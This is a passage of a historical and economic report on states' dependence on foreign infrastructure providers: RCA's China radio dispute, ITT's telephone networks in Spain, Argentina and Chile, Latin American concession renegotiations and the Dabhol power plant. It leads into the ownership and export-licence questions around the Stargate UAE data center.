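The third clause left both sides free to make radio agreements with other nations. RCA inferred that China could not make another agreement with an American company, while China inferred that it could deal with anyone. The tribunal said that the clause did not settle the question, because its purpose was to keep China from depending on companies of a single nationality.

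RCA had already won a similar dispute with Czechoslovakia, whose postal administration had agreed to transmit its messages "exclusively" over RCA's service. RCA's agreement with China did not contain that word, but both parties gave the difference little weight in their arguments. The tribunal did not reinterpret the Czechoslovak agreement, but suggested that the word "exclusively" might justify reading it more strictly.

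#### The limits on China's freedom

RCA lost the case but kept a valuable position. The United Nations text includes a long set of recommendations on how China should treat the two services. RCA's was to remain the main direct radio route to the United States and carry all messages for which senders had not chosen a route. China was not to advertise Mackay's service, seek customers for it, or let Mackay use RCA's technical information.

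China also had to give the two services separate equipment and staff, because the tribunal thought a shared station would delay RCA's messages whenever it was sending Mackay's. China could therefore have a second American partner, but it had to pay for a second installation. The arbitrators split the costs of the case equally and left either side free to bring a new case over how China ran the two services.

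## ITT's telephone networks in Spain, Argentina and Chile, 1924–1973

RCA lost its case because China had never expressly promised to deal with it alone. Another American company, International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), obtained promises of that kind when it sold its telephone networks to Spain in 1945 and Argentina in 1946. Both states agreed to keep buying equipment from ITT's factories. Chile took over ITT's network in 1971 without an agreement, and the company claimed on an insurance policy from the US government.

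### The network and the factories

In 1924 ITT was four years old, with experience in Puerto Rico and Cuba but no technology of its own (Álvaro-Moya, 2011, *International Business, Diplomacy and Local Networking*). In 1925 it bought the foreign factories of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, which had to sell them under American antitrust law. By 1930 ITT's manufacturing company had 15 factories in Europe.

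ITT could now earn money twice from the same network, by selling it switches and cables and by charging for calls. A concession gave ITT's factories a customer with little reason to buy elsewhere. A government could also take the network more easily than the rest of the business, since ITT held patents and employed engineers in many countries.

A state that wanted another supplier had few to choose from. In the early years of automatic exchanges, four companies each owned a competing system. ITT and the German company AEG first joined forces against Siemens and Ericsson, and then all four agreed to divide the European and Latin American markets among themselves.

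### Spain: the contract of 1924

Before 1924, many small companies ran Spain's telephones, using equipment that was hard to interconnect. ITT founded the Compañía Telefónica Nacional de España, or Telefónica, on April 19, 1924, according to *1920s*, a page of Telefónica's company history. *Telefónica de España* reports that a royal decree of August 25 authorized the government to grant the company a national monopoly.

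ITT's contract in Spain ran for 20 years and required at least 80 percent of the staff to be Spanish. To win it, ITT also promised to build an equipment factory there. ITT beat Ericsson and a company from Antwerp with the help of the American ambassador, who lobbied for ITT without the State Department's consent.

The number of telephones almost doubled within a year, and by 1928 automatic exchanges served more than half the lines. ITT's Spanish manufacturer, Standard Eléctrica, soon had two factories, but the more complex equipment still came from ITT plants elsewhere in Europe.

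According to Telefónica's *1940s*, the state received a 10 percent participation fee and would have had to pay in gold to take the network back. Álvaro-Moya adds that the state had to repay ITT's investment if it nationalized the company. ITT had to transfer most of its shares to Spaniards before the contract ended in August 1944, but could have extra time to make up for any period when it had been unable to exercise its rights.

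The purchase price therefore depended on how much investment the state recognized. After the civil war of 1936–1939, the government's delegates on the board held up approval of Telefónica's accounts for every year since the war began. This left the size of ITT's investment in dispute as the purchase date approached. The delegates also obstructed new investment and higher charges.

### How Washington protected ITT, and when it refused

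In October 1924 the State Department told ITT not to expect diplomatic help, because the monopoly was practically a department of the Spanish government. The State Department reversed its position in 1931, when Spain's new republican government supported a bill to cancel the contract and seize the company. American diplomats warned that the dispute would deter other foreign investors, and at the end of 1932 the prime minister, Manuel Azaña, postponed the bill.

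ITT worked for both sides during the Spanish Civil War. After General Franco won, he kept its American executives out of Telefónica's management. The US government tied their return to a loan that paid for 250,000 bales of cotton, and later to the prospect of more credit. The executives regained their posts in August 1940, and the State Department promptly authorized a delivery of petrol.

The American government's help was limited, however. In 1941 ITT wanted to sell its stake in Telefónica, and Germany offered to finance a purchase by Spanish banks, but the American authorities objected. ITT then proposed a British-financed sale for about $64 million, under which its British affiliate would have appointed a third of Telefónica's executives, including the chief engineer and the treasurer. The State and Treasury departments did not support that plan either, and the sale did not go ahead.

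### The sale of 1945

When talks began in 1944, the Spanish government offered about a third of the amount set out in the 1924 contract. Sosthenes Behn, ITT's president, walked out in August, and the American ambassador sent a formal protest. In September Spain ordered public utilities to replace their foreign executives within three months. It also refused to recognize the Telefónica board's decisions until Spaniards held most of the shares.

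The two sides finally agreed in May 1945. The state bought ITT's holding, which gave it 79 percent of the company by Telefónica's account. Telefónica also signed two contracts with ITT. One made Standard Eléctrica its exclusive equipment supplier, and under the other, ITT became its technical adviser.

The government was short of foreign currency and paid in installments. It considered changing the payment terms unilaterally but decided against it because the United States might intervene. It finished paying in 1952, ahead of schedule.

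In December 1946 the state gave Telefónica a new contract that raised the state's fee from 10 to 15 percent, replaced the gold clause with an indemnity, and let the state end the concession for serious breaches. These were better terms than the state had ever had from ITT, but by then it owned most of Telefónica.

ITT's influence outlasted its ownership by well over a decade. The Spanish managers had spent their careers under ITT, and they relied on American advisers for the few organizational changes they made. Álvaro-Moya finds that this influence began to fade only in the late 1950s, as those managers retired and the state took more seats on the board. Standard Eléctrica lost its exclusive position in the 1960s but remained the main supplier until the 1970s, according to Álvaro-Moya's earlier *Redes empresariales, inversión directa extranjera y monopolio* (2007).

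### Argentina: a purchase with two contracts attached

ITT bought Argentina's main telephone company, the Unión Telefónica, from its British owners in 1929. Ten years later the company had 89 percent of the country's telephones. But it had no concession from Congress, only national, provincial and municipal permits, according to Belini, in *Peronismo, nacionalizaciones y sociedades mixtas* ("Peronism, nationalizations and mixed companies"). These permits gave ITT much weaker legal protection than its Spanish contract.

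Pressure on the company increased after a military coup in 1943. That October the government ordered a study of how to replace all foreign employees in telecommunications as quickly as possible, the American ambassador reported in *The Ambassador in Argentina (Armour) to the Secretary of State*.

President Juan Perón and Behn signed the sale on September 3, 1946, watched closely by British diplomats who were negotiating over the railways. Argentina paid ITT 319 million pesos, or about $95 million, in New York and assumed 131 million pesos of the company's bonds, for a total of 450 million. The finance minister said experts for the two sides had valued the assets at 500 to 700 million, so the price was 10 to 36 percent below their estimates. Critics replied that the estimates made too little allowance for old and obsolete equipment.

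ITT also got two ten-year contracts:

- As technical adviser, it would receive 3 percent of the network's gross receipts for five years and 2.5 percent for the next five.
- Its local manufacturer, Standard Electric Argentina, would supply the network's equipment at 10 percent above the cost of production.

Perón defended the contracts by saying that the state had no team of experts, could not create one overnight, and wanted to use ITT's future patents.

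The supply contract gave ITT a reason to let costs rise. The manufacturer would earn 10 on a switchboard that cost 100 to make, and 15 on one that cost 150. The railway guarantee in India had created a similar incentive, although the state's engineers had to approve the spending. *Economic Survey*, a liberal Argentine weekly, argued that the government would not be able to check ITT's costs, because most of the components would at first come from abroad. It also warned that the supply monopoly might cost Argentina more than any price it would have had to pay to expropriate the company.

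The director of a Swiss bank took the same view from the seller's side. In an opinion the British embassy sent to London, he called the deal excellent business for ITT and thought control over ten years of purchases mattered much more than the price.

The advisory fee was fairly modest by comparison. If receipts had stayed at their 1948 level of 125.3 million pesos, ten years of advice would have cost about 34 million, or 8 percent of the purchase price. To earn as much from the official margin on equipment, ITT would have had to sell goods that cost about 340 million pesos to make. The banker's prediction therefore required very large orders or inflated costs, and he expected ITT to overcharge.

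#### After the takeover

Miguel Miranda, the head of the central bank, wanted private Argentine investors to share ownership with the state. He set up a mixed company, EMTA, that guaranteed shareholders a 4 percent dividend, but the government appointed every director. It dismissed the first board in April 1947 because of inflated payments for trucks and buildings. Investors began to sell their shares, and in March 1948 Perón dissolved EMTA and put the network under direct state control.

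The network's finances deteriorated quickly.

| Million pesos | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 98.8 | 108.6 | 125.3 |
| Operating costs | 73.8 | 98.0 | 124.0 |
| Operating result | 25.0 | 10.6 | 1.3 |

Three percent of the 1948 receipts is almost 3.8 million pesos, nearly three times the operating result. Because ITT's fee depended on receipts, it rose while the profits disappeared.

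But ITT did not cause the collapse. Average wages rose 63 percent in the first year, the workforce grew 43 percent between 1945 and 1948, and the government did not raise telephone charges until January 1949. ITT's advisers had recommended higher charges and warned against the hiring. In 1947 they complained that EMTA's directors paid them too little attention. Later that year officials considered asking ITT to help run the company for a year or two while the staff learned the business.

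The network added a record 42,350 telephones in 1947, but the waiting list grew from about 137,000 in 1945 to 267,000 in 1949. Equipment was scarce worldwide after the war, and from 1948 Argentina was also short of foreign currency. A free choice of suppliers might have lowered prices but would not have solved either shortage.

### Chile: interference, takeover and insurance

ITT had owned the Chile Telephone Company since 1927. In 1970 Salvador Allende, a socialist, ran for president on a program that included bringing the telephone company under Chilean ownership. The Senate Select Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report based on intelligence files and testimony, found that ITT had secretly offered the CIA $1 million to support Allende's conservative opponent, Jorge Alessandri. The CIA refused the money but advised ITT on how to give money to Alessandri itself,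 and ITT passed at least $350,000 to his campaign.

Harold Geneen, ITT's chairman, told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that "ITT did not take any steps to block the election" of Allende. The payments contradict his statement, which The Harvard Crimson quotes in *The Discreet Lies of ITT*.

The Senate report says that after the election, a CIA official asked ITT to help put economic pressure on Chile, and the company listened but did not actively respond. Both ITT and the US government sent money to people connected with *El Mercurio*, a newspaper chain hostile to Allende. The committee's staff found no evidence that the United States was directly involved in the coup that overthrew him in September 1973.

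#### The takeover and the claim

Allende's government took over management of the telephone company on September 29, 1971. ITT's investment had a book value of about $153 million, of which the US government had insured $108.5 million, according to the notes to the arbitration award, *International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation, Sud America-Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1974).

The Chilean government and ITT tried to agree on a price. The Archivo Nacional de Chile's *Negociaciones Gobierno de Chile con ITT* lists a Chilean formula for buying ITT's shares, dated March 8, 1972, and a letter of April 21 in which ITT asked to continue the talks. The two sides did not reach a deal, and ITT pursued its insurance claim.

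The insurer was the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a US government agency that sold American companies insurance against political risks such as expropriation. Such insurance gives specific and fairly narrow protection, whereas investment treaties protect investors broadly and at no charge, as Gupta explains in *The Relationship between Political Risk Insurance Policies and International Investment Agreements*. ITT claimed $95 million, but OPIC refused to pay, saying the company had not met the conditions of its policies.

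The policies did not cover a seizure that the investor had provoked, unless the investor had acted at the specific request of the US government. ITT's interference in the election and its attempts to persuade Washington to pressure Chile therefore put its claim at risk. The arbitrators noted in the award that the CIA had not told ITT that their discussions with each other were improper, and that OPIC had never told its customers to stay away from the US government.

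The arbitrators also had to consider the telephone company's debt to ITT. The policies excluded losses from ordinary insolvency, but Chile's actions had weakened the company's ability to repay. The summary in *International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation Sud America v. Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1983) treats this as a question of "creeping" expropriation, in which a state takes an investment gradually. OPIC conceded that nobody had thought the company could obtain a rate increase.

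On November 4, 1974, the arbitrators upheld ITT's claim. They decided only what the insurer owed under its policies, not what Chile owed under international law.

#### The settlement

Chile's military government formally nationalized the company in a December 1974 decree, published in English as *Chile* (1975). It agreed to pay $135.2 million for ITT's shares and loans, according to the Dow Jones News Service's *ITT Settles Chile Claims With OPIC*. That was 88 percent of the 1971 book value, although ITT had waited more than three years for an agreement.

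OPIC bought $35 million of Chile's promissory notes from ITT and guaranteed others. It also returned $4 million in premiums that ITT had paid since the takeover. Through the insurance, ITT got some of its money at once, while the US government became Chile's creditor and took on much of the risk that Chile would not pay.

### Did the states still depend on ITT?

| | Spain | Argentina | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
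| How the state gained control | Purchase, 1945 | Purchase, 1946 | Takeover in 1971, nationalization in 1974 |
| Price | Below ITT's demands in the early talks; paid by 1952 | 450 million pesos with debt, 10–36 percent below experts' estimates | $135.2 million, 12 percent below book value |
| Later business for ITT | Exclusive supply into the 1960s, technical advice | Ten-year supply and advice contracts | None in the reported settlement |
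| Role of the United States | Loans, fuel and protests | The ambassador helped bring about the sale | Insured ITT and bought or guaranteed Chilean notes |

Spain is the clearest example of a state that owned a network and still depended on its former owner. Álvaro-Moya argues that Telefónica's need for ITT's technology helped ITT negotiate good terms, as did ITT's Spanish partners and the US government. Even after the sale, ITT accounted for about a fifth of all American direct investment in Spain.

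But much of this dependence came from the contracts. A state with ITT exchanges and ITT-trained engineers needed some agreement with the company to get parts and advice, but it did not necessarily need to exclude other suppliers. Ericsson already ran about 8 percent of Argentina's telephones and could have competed for new orders. Mixing systems would have had drawbacks, as Spain had found before 1924, but exclusive contracts kept states from threatening to switch even where switching was practical.

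Spain and Argentina probably granted ITT exclusivity as partial compensation for its networks. Spain was short of foreign currency and could offer ITT future orders instead of dollars. Argentina could still pay in dollars in 1946, but Belini notes that it paid less than ITT had asked for, while the contracts assured the company of large profits later. In both countries, the purchase price understated the full cost of the deal.

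Chile does not show that a state can avoid dependence by taking over a network without a deal. *ITT in Chile*, an article from about eighteen months into Allende's presidency, notes that ITT also assembled and manufactured telephone equipment in the country. The network may still have needed ITT's parts, even though the reported settlement included no supply contract.

Dependence on ITT's equipment also did not give the company control over how the states ran their networks. Argentina's managers ignored its advice, and its influence in Spain faded without a confrontation. Telephone technology changed gradually between the 1930s and the 1970s, so an exchange could stay useful for years without being replaced by a new model. The states needed ITT mainly for repairs and expansion, and Spain had two decades to train its own managers and find other suppliers. AI chips and models may need replacing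 or updating much sooner than telephone exchanges did.

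## Build-operate-transfer contracts and how often they were renegotiated, 1985–2001

ITT kept a guaranteed customer for its equipment when it sold its telephone networks in Spain and Argentina. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies building power stations and water plants in developing countries also often wanted a guaranteed customer before starting work. Many got one through build-operate-transfer (BOT) contracts, in which a state utility promised to pay for most of a plant's output for years.

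In Latin America, governments and companies renegotiated about 30 percent of the infrastructure contracts they signed between the mid-1980s and 2000. The rate was much lower in electricity, where long purchase commitments were common. But even with an unusually strong commitment behind it, India's Dabhol power station stood idle two years after it opened because the buyer had stopped paying.

### How lenders get their money back

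A build-operate-transfer (BOT) company usually has no business apart from the plant it builds. Its owners put in some of the money and borrow the rest. According to Guasch, the loan is usually secured by the contract to supply the service, so lenders want to know whether the buyer has to pay and whether it can.

In an invented example, a 1,000-megawatt power station costs $1 billion. The owners provide $300 million, and banks lend $700 million at 8 percent for 15 years. Each year, loan payments are about $82 million, upkeep costs $13 million, and the owners want $45 million, a 15 percent return. The station therefore has to bring in about $140 million a year on top of its fuel costs. Running at 90 percent of capacity, it produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so fixed costs are about 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fuel adds 3 cents, making the price 4.8 cents.

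Suppose a recession cuts demand in half. Without an offtake commitment, the company collects only $70 million toward its fixed costs, less than it owes the banks. If the utility has committed to pay for 90 percent of capacity, it still owes the full $140 million. The banks get their money, but the utility now pays almost 6.6 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses.

BOT companies can also face the currency problem that hurt Argentina's British-owned railways, usually because their debts are in dollars. Suppose all of a company's costs are in dollars and the local currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar. If the contract sets the price in local currency, the company's revenue falls from $140 million to $112 million, and its owners receive $17 million instead of $45 million. If the contract sets the price in dollars, the utility needs 25 percent more local currency to pay the same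 bill.

| What goes wrong | Users pay the company in local currency | A utility has committed to pay in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Demand falls | Company loses | Utility loses |
| The currency falls | Company loses | Utility loses |
| The state breaks the contract | Company and lenders lose | Company and lenders lose, unless a guarantor pays |

The commitment leaves the company exposed to political risk and may increase it, because a state that carries the other two risks has more to gain by refusing to pay. Argentina's utility contracts linked prices to the dollar, but after the 2001 crisis the government converted them into devalued pesos and refused any significant increase. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2005), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, report that companies brought 62 cases to the World Bank's arbitration center. Guasch estimates that this kind of risk adds 2 to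 6 percentage points to the cost of capital, and that an extra 5 points raises user prices by about 20 percent.

A commitment from a nearly insolvent utility is worth little, so lenders may ask the utility to set aside part of its revenue in a separate account, or ask the government for a guarantee. Guasch points out that with such a guarantee, a BOT contract amounts to a government-guaranteed loan combined with a performance contract. The contract can still bring in a competent builder, but it does not help a government that nobody would lend to.

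A build-operate-transfer contract can also hide how much the government owes. Georgetown University's Psaros Center (2026) notes that some governments discovered they had committed to decades of payments without properly telling their legislatures.

### How often Latin American contracts changed

Guasch counted renegotiations of prices, investment plans, exclusive rights, guarantees, fees, service standards or contract length. His tables cover 942 contracts in 17 countries.

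| Sector | Contracts | Renegotiated | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 273 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Energy | 256 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Transport | 276 | 151 | 54.7 |
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 102 | 74.4 |
| All | 942 | 281 | 30 |

Excluding telecommunications, where governments mostly sold their telephone companies outright, the overall renegotiation rate is 41.5 percent. This rate varied greatly by country and was 65 percent in Brazil and 9 percent in Chile.

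The first renegotiation came on average 2.2 years after the award, with averages of 1.6 years in water and 3.1 in transport. These averages are probably too low, because many contracts were only a few years old in 2000 and the data would not include any later changes. For the same reason, the share of contracts eventually renegotiated must be higher than 30 percent.

Companies made 61 percent of the requests to renegotiate, governments made 26 percent, and the two made the rest jointly. The results mostly favored the companies. Prices rose in 62 percent of the renegotiated contracts and fell in 19 percent. In 69 percent, the company got more time to make investments it had promised, and in 62 percent it no longer had to make some of them. The parties extended 38 percent of the contracts.

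Guasch also compared contracts by how governments had awarded and regulated them.

| Lower rate | Percent renegotiated | Higher rate | Percent renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator in place | 17 | No regulator | 61 |
| Rate-of-return rule | 13 | Price cap | 42 |
| Award to the highest fee for the state | 11 | Award to the lowest price for users | 60 |
| Targets for results | 18 | Required investments | 70 |
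| Negotiated award* | 8 | Competitive auction* | 46 |

*Without telecommunications.

A price cap sets the most a company can charge, so the company loses money if its costs rise unexpectedly. Under a rate-of-return rule, the regulator adjusts prices to give the company a fair return. Companies made 83 percent of the requests to renegotiate under price caps and 26 percent under rate-of-return rules. Prices under rate-of-return rules could rise without anyone changing the contract, so the lower renegotiation rate doesn't mean users paid less.

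A company that wins a contract by offering users the lowest price pays nothing up front, so it has less to lose if it threatens to leave. Contracts that require investment lead to disputes about what counts as investment. Some companies argued that severance pay for dismissed workers did.

#### Bidding low and asking for more

Some companies probably expected to renegotiate when they bid. In 2001 the winning bidder for Lima's airport offered the state 47 percent of gross revenue and more than $1 billion of investment. It soon asked for changes, and at the end of 2003 the government agreed to adjust both promises.

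Peru had been firmer with the buyer of four regional electricity companies. In 1998 the buyer offered a price that valued them at $485 million, about twice the value the regulator used to set electricity prices. The buyer later asked the regulator to use the purchase price instead, which would have made customers pay for its high bid. The regulator refused, and the government took the companies back in 2002.

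Refusals like this were unusual. Guasch cites a worldwide count in which only 48 of 2,485 private infrastructure projects from 1990 to 2001 were cancelled. The World Bank notes that construction delays strengthen the company's position, because governments are often under political pressure to deliver what they have promised. Giving in can be very expensive. Mexico's 1997 rescue of a program of 52 private toll roads cost $7 billion to $12 billion.

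### Why negotiated contracts stayed closed

Surprisingly, privately negotiated contracts were renegotiated less often than auctioned ones. Guasch argues that a company negotiating alone with a government can get generous terms at the start, so it has no reason to ask for more later. He warns against treating the 8 percent renegotiation rate as a reason to prefer negotiated awards, and cites research in which competitive bidding cut costs by more than 20 percent.

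Suppose a company wins an auction by offering to supply water for 100 and later gets the price raised to 115. Another company negotiates a price of 125 and never asks for a change. The second contract looks more stable, but users pay more under it.

Much of the gap may come from differences between sectors rather than from how governments awarded the contracts. Outside telecommunications, 143 of the 184 negotiated awards were in energy, where renegotiation was rare. Only 95 of the 451 auctioned contracts were in energy, and the rest were in transport and water. If contracts in each sector had been renegotiated at that sector's average rate, the overall rates would have been about 20 percent for negotiated awards and 51 percent for auctions. The mix of sectors could therefore account for some 30 points of the actual gap of 38 percentage points. This calculation is rough because Guasch's totals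 by award method do not quite match his totals by sector.

It is harder to say why energy contracts changed so rarely. Guasch gives competition as one reason, since a government that can turn to other suppliers has less to fear from a company's threat to leave. But a utility that has promised to pay for 90 percent of a plant's capacity cannot save much by switching, so generous original terms seem the better explanation for power stations with such commitments. Guasch also says that many electricity companies were happy to keep their existing contracts, and that governments asked for the few changes.

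### What the regressions add

The comparisons so far use raw rates. A country that sets up a regulator before awarding contracts probably also writes better contracts, so the gap between 17 and 61 percent likely overstates the regulator's effect. Guasch used regressions to adjust for other features of the contracts and countries, and estimated that having a regulator lowered the chance of renegotiation by 20 to 40 percentage points, while devaluations and similar shocks raised it by 10 to 15.

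In a 2006 version of their paper, Guasch, Laffont and Straub studied 307 transport and water contracts from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. The parties had renegotiated 162 of them. The analysis focuses on the 94 cases in which the government initiated the renegotiation.

A government may choose contract terms with later interference in mind. To correct for this, the researchers predicted each contract's terms partly from how common the same terms were in other countries at the time, which a single country's politics should not affect. After the correction, price caps made a government-led renegotiation 12 to 15 percentage points more likely, and minimum-income guarantees made it 4 to 5 points more likely. Governments were 12 to 14 points less likely to renegotiate contracts for projects that used only private money.

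The researchers think the result mainly reflects cases in which a price cap was too low and the government stepped in to keep the service going. Governments might also want to reopen a cap when a company earns too much.

Auctions increased the chance of renegotiation by 10 to 12 percentage points. This sample contains no power stations, so the mix of energy and other sectors cannot fully explain why auctioned contracts were renegotiated more often. The benefit of having a regulator was about half as large as in company-led cases, and the corrected estimates were often too imprecise to confirm any benefit. A regulator appeared to matter most in countries with more corruption.

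Politics seems to have mattered too. Of the 94 government-led renegotiations, 79 percent came after the first national election of the contract's life and before the second. But 57 were in Mexico and 36 in Brazil, with peaks in 1995 and 1999 that each followed both a national election and a sharp devaluation. Even regressions that adjust for economic shocks may therefore not fully separate the effects of elections from those of devaluations.

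In this sample, 94 renegotiations were government-led, 53 were company-led and 15 were joint, which casts doubt on the claim that companies start most renegotiations. Guasch's percentages for transport and water imply only about 65 government-led cases across the whole region, fewer than in this smaller sample from the same database. Guasch describes his figures as shares of requests, which may explain part of the difference, but the two studies probably also classified some cases differently. The 61 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about who usually starts a renegotiation.

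### Later counts

Renegotiation did not become rarer after 2000. *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) covers public-private partnerships, which include concessions and BOT contracts. By 2013 the parties had renegotiated 68 percent of Latin American contracts, with rates of 78 percent in transport and 87 percent in water. The rate in electricity was 41 percent, about four times the earlier figure. The first renegotiation came after about a year on average. No government keeps official statistics against which to check these numbers.

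Their figures for roads between 1993 and 2010 show that two countries can renegotiate similar shares of their concessions at very different costs. Chile renegotiated 18 of its 21 concessions and Colombia 21 of 25. But Colombia changed its contracts about 20 times each, at an average cost to the government of $267 million per concession, roughly the average initial value of the contracts. In Chile the average cost was $47 million, the government started 84 percent of the changes, and most changes paid for additional works.

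Worldwide, the Global Infrastructure Hub found 48 renegotiations among 146 projects that secured financing between 2005 and 2015, or 33 percent. Many of these projects were still young, and the estimated rate rises to 45 percent by a project's tenth year. Companies and governments started equal numbers of renegotiations. The most common cause was rising costs. Thirteen renegotiations raised prices and 10 lowered them.

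In the same study, the World Bank gives a renegotiation rate of 58 percent for Latin America. Brazil's government raised that rate by unilaterally changing electricity prices in 2012.

### Dabhol: a power station without a second bidder

In June 1992 a team from Enron, an American energy company, arrived in Bombay, the capital of the Indian state of Maharashtra. Within three days it signed a memorandum with the state's electricity board for a power plant of at least 2,000 megawatts at Dabhol, on the coast. According to *The Enron Story*, a monograph by the Indian research group Prayas, the plant would equal about a fifth of the state's generating capacity. Enron owned 80 percent of the Dabhol Power Company, and General Electric and Bechtel 10 percent each. The company and the state agreed on the contract to purchase its power in December 1993.

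The state never invited a second bidder. A committee of state ministers that reviewed the project in 1995 found no sign in the files that officials had checked Enron's accounts or experience. Human Rights Watch's copy of the committee's *Report of the Cabinet Sub-Committee to Review the Dabhol Power Project* sets out the main terms:

- For 20 years, the board would buy power equal to 90 percent of the plant's capacity.
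- A formula set the price in dollars, with increases built in.
- Maharashtra guaranteed the board's payments, and India's central government backed that guarantee.
- The plant would run on imported fuel, first oil and later liquefied natural gas.

Dabhol was a build-own-operate project, so the company did not have to hand over the plant automatically. After 20 years, the board could extend the purchase contract or require the company to sell it the plant at half its depreciated replacement cost. If a new plant would cost $2 billion and Dabhol was half worn out, the board would pay $500 million.

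The Indian authorities had asked the World Bank for advice, and in April 1993 the Bank advised against the project. It considered the plant too large and its power too expensive, and saw no proof that demand would grow as fast as forecast. It later suggested redesigning the plant to serve periods of higher demand and sharing it among several states. The purchase commitment, by contrast, made one state pay for the plant as if it ran almost all the time. A state that commits to computing capacity years ahead relies on a similar forecast of demand.

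#### Cancelled and revived

Opposition to Dabhol became an issue in the 1995 state election. The winning alliance had promised to review the project and cancel it if it harmed the state. Its ministers concluded that the construction cost was inflated by at least 25 percent compared with other gas-fired projects, and that a 25 percent return was excessive. They recommended repudiating the 695-megawatt first phase and cancelling the 1,320-megawatt second phase.

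These ministers had campaigned against the project, so their report is not neutral. But the World Bank, which had no stake in the election, had made similar criticisms of the plant's size and cost two years earlier.

On August 3, 1995, Chief Minister Manohar Joshi announced that the state would stop the first phase and cancel the second, Human Rights Watch reports. He told the legislature that the contract was "an anti-Maharashtra agreement." In November, Enron's representative met Bal Thackeray, the most powerful figure in one of the ruling parties, and talks resumed. The state accepted a revised deal in January 1996 and settled its terms the next month.

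The project's size remained a problem after the reversal. The first phase, which began generating in May 1999, had a capacity of 740 megawatts, and the second was to add 1,444. The total of 2,184 megawatts was 8 percent more than the capacity of the project the ministers had wanted to cancel.

Guasch observes that in Latin America, the party that reopens a negotiated contract is usually a new government questioning its predecessor's deal. This part of the story fits that pattern well. It fits the obsolescing bargain less well, because the state turned against the project long before the investors finished the first phase.

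#### The commitment in practice

After Dabhol opened, the board cancelled its purchases from a local company that charged less than half as much, according to IJGlobal, a trade publication on infrastructure finance. It did so because its purchase commitment required it to pay Dabhol, while it had no obligation to the local company. If a unit cost 10 from Dabhol and 4 from the local company, the board saved 4 by cancelling the local unit but would have saved little or nothing by cancelling Dabhol's.

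By June 2000 Maharashtra's electricity board reportedly owed Dabhol $50 million. People's Archive of Rural India's *Background on Enron's Dabhol Power Project* puts the price of Dabhol's power in 2001 at four times what domestic producers charged. Fuel had become more expensive, and if the board was using less power than it had to pay for, the fixed charges were also spread over fewer units. Payments due for Dabhol's power would have exceeded the state's budget for primary and secondary education. The second phase would have almost tripled the plant's capacity.

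In January 2001 Maharashtra stopped paying for Dabhol's electricity, starting with the $22 million bill for December, and then tried to cancel the purchase contract. The state's guarantee was of limited use by then because the state could not afford the electricity. Selling the surplus to neighboring states was also difficult. ICMR's business case study *The Enron Saga* explains that Gujarat was recovering from an earthquake and that Madhya Pradesh's electricity board was in even worse financial shape than Maharashtra's. Maharashtra asked the central government to have its power company, NTPC, buy a stake in Dabhol.

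Lenders stopped funding the second phase in March, when it was about 90 percent complete, according to CIRC, an Indian institute that studies regulation. The Dabhol company began arbitration in London in April and shut the plant in May.

Neither side was in a strong position. Enron could not move the plant or easily find another buyer, and Maharashtra had promised to pay whether or not it used the electricity. Unlike Spain after it bought ITT's network, the state did not need the company's parts or engineers. It had access to cheaper electricity and was tied to Dabhol mainly by the contract.

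The arbitration had not produced a settlement when Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after its accounting fraud came to light. Indian receivers took control of the plant in 2004, and a new company, Ratnagiri Gas and Power, later acquired it. Under the original contract, the Dabhol company could have kept the plant at least until the 20-year purchase agreement ended.

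## Stargate UAE: ownership, operation and export licences

At Dabhol, American companies built the plant and an Indian state agreed to buy the power. Stargate UAE, an AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi, largely reverses those roles. G42, an Emirati company, is building it and probably owns the chips, while the American company OpenAI is the customer. The host country therefore seems to have more money at risk than the foreign provider. But the chips come from American companies, and G42's permission to receive them without a licence expires on April 6, 2027.

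### How far the project has come

The project began with an AI agreement that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would lead a group of companies building a 5-gigawatt campus, starting with 1 gigawatt. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, so the company's interests are hard to separate from the state's.

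Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published a week after the visit, lists Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners alongside G42 and sets a target of 200 megawatts in 2026. On December 8, Nagraj reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) that two buildings with room for those 200 megawatts were complete.

Finished buildings do not prove that the chips inside are working. The Emirati ambassador in Washington confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of Nvidia chips had reached the country, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. He did not link them to this site. The embassy expects 500 megawatts across the campus in 2026, far more than the two buildings can provide.

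Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an independent estimate updated on November 18, still showed no capacity in use. It projected these dates and costs, measuring computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip.

| | First 200 megawatts | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date | December 2026 | January 2028 |
| Computing power (H100 equivalents) | 253,000 | 2,021,000 |
| Cost | $7.6 billion | $37.9 billion |

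The dates are uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from November 2025. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), gives a lower cost of $30 billion for the full gigawatt.

The first two buildings account for a fifth of the planned electrical power and cost but only an eighth of the planned computing capacity, because Epoch AI expects later chips to do more with the same electricity. The other seven-eighths of the computing capacity the UAE hopes to get depends on later chip deliveries, which the United States can still block.

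### Who owns and controls each layer

The two governments and the companies have published few of the terms. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted in 2025 that the US government had not disclosed crucial details and might not have settled them.

| Layer | Owner | Who can stop or restrict it | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Emirati side | UAE authorities | Land title, power contract |
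| Building | Probably G42, the builder | G42, UAE authorities | Length of OpenAI's tenancy |
| Chips | Probably G42 | US government, for new deliveries | Oracle's share |
| Model weights | OpenAI | OpenAI | Where copies are, who may remove them |
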